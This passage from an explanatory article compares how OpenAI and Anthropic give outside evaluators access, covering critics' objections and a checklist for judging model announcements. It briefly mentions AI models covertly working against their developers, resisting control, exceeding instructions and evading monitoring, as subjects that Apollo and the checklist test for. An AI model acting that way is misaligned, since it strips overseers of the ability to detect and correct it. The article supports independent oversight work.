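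*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz) describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose what to examine within it. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's tests of finished models' behaviour are good enough. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

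Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. The two most detailed agreements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly resist control |
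| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; the company must join substantive talks with others |
| Material the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material it considers a security, intellectual-property or technical problem |
| Publication | Company has no veto; METR may contest redactions publicly | Company may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

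Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is useful, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly withdrawing it. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to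 speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the promise, but six people can examine only a small part of what a large developer does. Anthropic compared the six to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in big banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of procedure. He expected the METR staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

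Evaluators can examine a model before its public release. Several developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, which is useful because the danger may begin inside the company. If evaluators with this kind of access examined the models that worried Axios's sources and could publish their findings, outsiders would have much better grounds for deciding whom to believe.

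### A checklist for the next announcement

1. How many months ahead of trend is the model, and at what? Check whether the trend includes other developers' models and whether the tests still have room at the top.
2. Did the developer describe the dangerous ability before it saw the scores? If so, find out whether it has shown that the model crossed the threshold or only that it cannot rule this out.
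3. How closely did the tests resemble the real task? For hacking, look for active defenders and working security protections. For biology, look for trials in which people did the laboratory work.
4. How much does the model add to what people could already do with cheaper models or older tools?
5. Who can use the model now, and when will others have something similar? Compare that date with the time defenders need to repair their systems.
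6. Does the model exceed its instructions or evade monitoring, and what would contain it if it did?
7. Who is making the claim, and would they have made it anyway? Consider what they stand to gain, what they were able to examine, what they could not publish, and how their earlier warnings or reassurances turned out.
8. What would the proposed precaution cost, including to defenders, and how much harm would it avert? Demand less evidence for a cheap measure that the developer can reverse than for one that is expensive or permanent.
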